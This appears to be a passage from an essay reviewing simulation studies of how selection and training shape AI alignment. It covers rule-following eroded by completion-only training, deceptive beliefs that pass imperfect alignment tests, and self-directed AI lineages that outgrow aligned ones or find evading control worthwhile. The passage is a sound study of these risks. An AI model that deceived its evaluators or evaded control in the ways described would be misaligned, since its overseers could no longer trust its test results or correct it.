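Suppose people reward copies of an agent only when they follow the rule in some situation. After 100 cases, about 1% of the copies still break it. Developers then train the agent further in a test environment where an automatic scorer checks only whether the task is finished. The next table shows the effect, assuming someone checks one randomly chosen copy each time.

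| Earlier cases that rewarded the rule | Task-only cases until half the copies break the rule | Task-only cases until a violation is likely to have been seen |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

Reversing good conduct takes about as much task-only training as teaching it did, but violations appear much sooner. With a hundred times as much earlier experience, the first violation takes less than ten times as long to appear. Violations appear even sooner when many copies run at once. With 100 copies, all of them checked, a violation is likely after about four cases, even if the agent had 1,000 good cases before.

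Earlier training protects a learner much less if the learner forgets. If each new case moves it a tenth of the way towards the latest reward, seven task-only cases are enough to reverse its behaviour, however long the earlier training lasted.

Developers could instead build in an absolute prohibition, which later training can't undo. But then the agent can't learn that the prohibition was a mistake. If people reward the forbidden action in 5% of cases, a lineage that never takes it lasts only 20 cases on average.

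Real neural networks don't keep separate counts, so these figures are not forecasts for language models. Separate counts also leave out how bad conduct can spread from one kind of task to another, as it did in some of the experiments on cheating.

### Harmful beliefs that pass the test

Developers could try to prevent all this by testing every generation for alignment. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) examines what happens when the test is imperfect. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", each scored on how good it looks on the test and on how much good it does in the world. A deceptive belief looks good but does harm. Models with better test results contribute more to the next generation, regardless of their real-world effects.

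When the two scores were unrelated, the share of deceptive beliefs rose from an expected 25% to about 35%. When they matched perfectly, no deceptive beliefs remained. Stronger selection made the population settle faster but had little effect on the final share of deceptive beliefs, which was 19% to 21% across all the strengths Eicher tried.

In another version, the beliefs came from good, neutral and deceptive groups. The good and deceptive groups looked equally good on the test, so both displaced the neutral one. Even when only 10% of the beliefs came from the deceptive group, about 32% of the final beliefs were deceptive. Comparing these percentages exaggerates the increase, because the 10% counts only beliefs from the deceptive group, while the 32% counts any belief that looks good and does harm, and the other groups also contain some of those.

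Eicher found significantly less deception, with no loss of test performance, only when the simulation combined random changes to beliefs, evaluators who improved over time, and tests that adapted to the population. The simulation treats beliefs as separate items that models pass on intact, which greatly simplifies how one model influences the next.

### When does helping people pay?

In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because the machines depended on them. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask when selection would produce this behavior. In their model, an aligned copy of an AI system uses some of its resources to help people, while a self-directed copy uses all of its resources to make more copies.

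Helping people in general doesn't give a lineage an advantage. If it makes people richer and they buy more computing power for every AI system, self-directed rivals benefit without having helped. Protection against shared failures can give a lineage an advantage. Copies of one model may all fail together, and people may prefer to restore the ones that helped them.

Suppose that in a normal round a self-directed copy makes two copies and an aligned one makes one. In one round in ten, on average, a fault destroys every copy, and people restore only the aligned ones. A lineage with no aligned copies dies out at the first fault, and the lineage that grows fastest keeps 20% of its copies aligned. But if more than about 18% of the self-directed copies also come back after a fault, either because people restore them by mistake or because they recover without help, the fastest-growing lineage has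 no aligned copies.

Lo and Zhao likewise find that alignment that puts an AI system at a disadvantage survives only if people target their help accurately enough and AI systems continue to need it. Both can fail over time. AI systems may get better at recovering by themselves, or become so numerous that people can restore only a few. People may also stop checking which systems deserve help, since checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefit.

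Punishing self-directed systems works only within a range of severity. Weak penalties don't deter them, and very strong ones can make looking aligned or evading control more worthwhile than being aligned. Alignment that depends on penalties tends to disappear after they end. Any that survives may be too little to prevent human decline. But as long as AI systems can't recover without people, a shrinking human population also weakens AI, so under the model's assumptions AI can't drive people to extinction.

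The model assumes that copies inherit the behaviour of the original AI system and that people decide which systems to restore based on how well those systems treated them. At present, a company has a simpler reason to restore a failed system, which is that customers pay for it.

### Testing the models on real systems

Harris's result about deception would be the easiest to test on a small scale. Researchers could let two groups of AI agents redesign themselves for many rounds, allocating computing power by human ratings in one group and by automatic tests in the other. They would need a measure of deception that doesn't affect the allocation. If Harris is right, deception of evaluators should increase more in the group rated by humans.

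Researchers could test the predictions about later training by teaching copies of an open model to follow a rule, giving some copies far more examples than others, and then training them all on tasks that reward only completion. They would mainly measure how soon each copy first breaks the rule. Brennan and colleagues also propose making the task more valuable while keeping the reason for the rule the same, which needs no retraining. An agent that weighs the task's value against that reason by a fixed formula will break the rule more often as the value rises, but one that goes by what people rewarded in similar situations will not.

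Eicher's simulation depends on how closely test scores match real effects. Measuring that would require records of what models did after release, including harm that users didn't notice. Lo and Zhao's model needs data on which AI systems people bring back after a failure and why. Failures that destroy every copy of a model are rare, so researchers would probably have to start with decisions to retire models and check whether companies keep the models that treated users better or just the ones that earned more.
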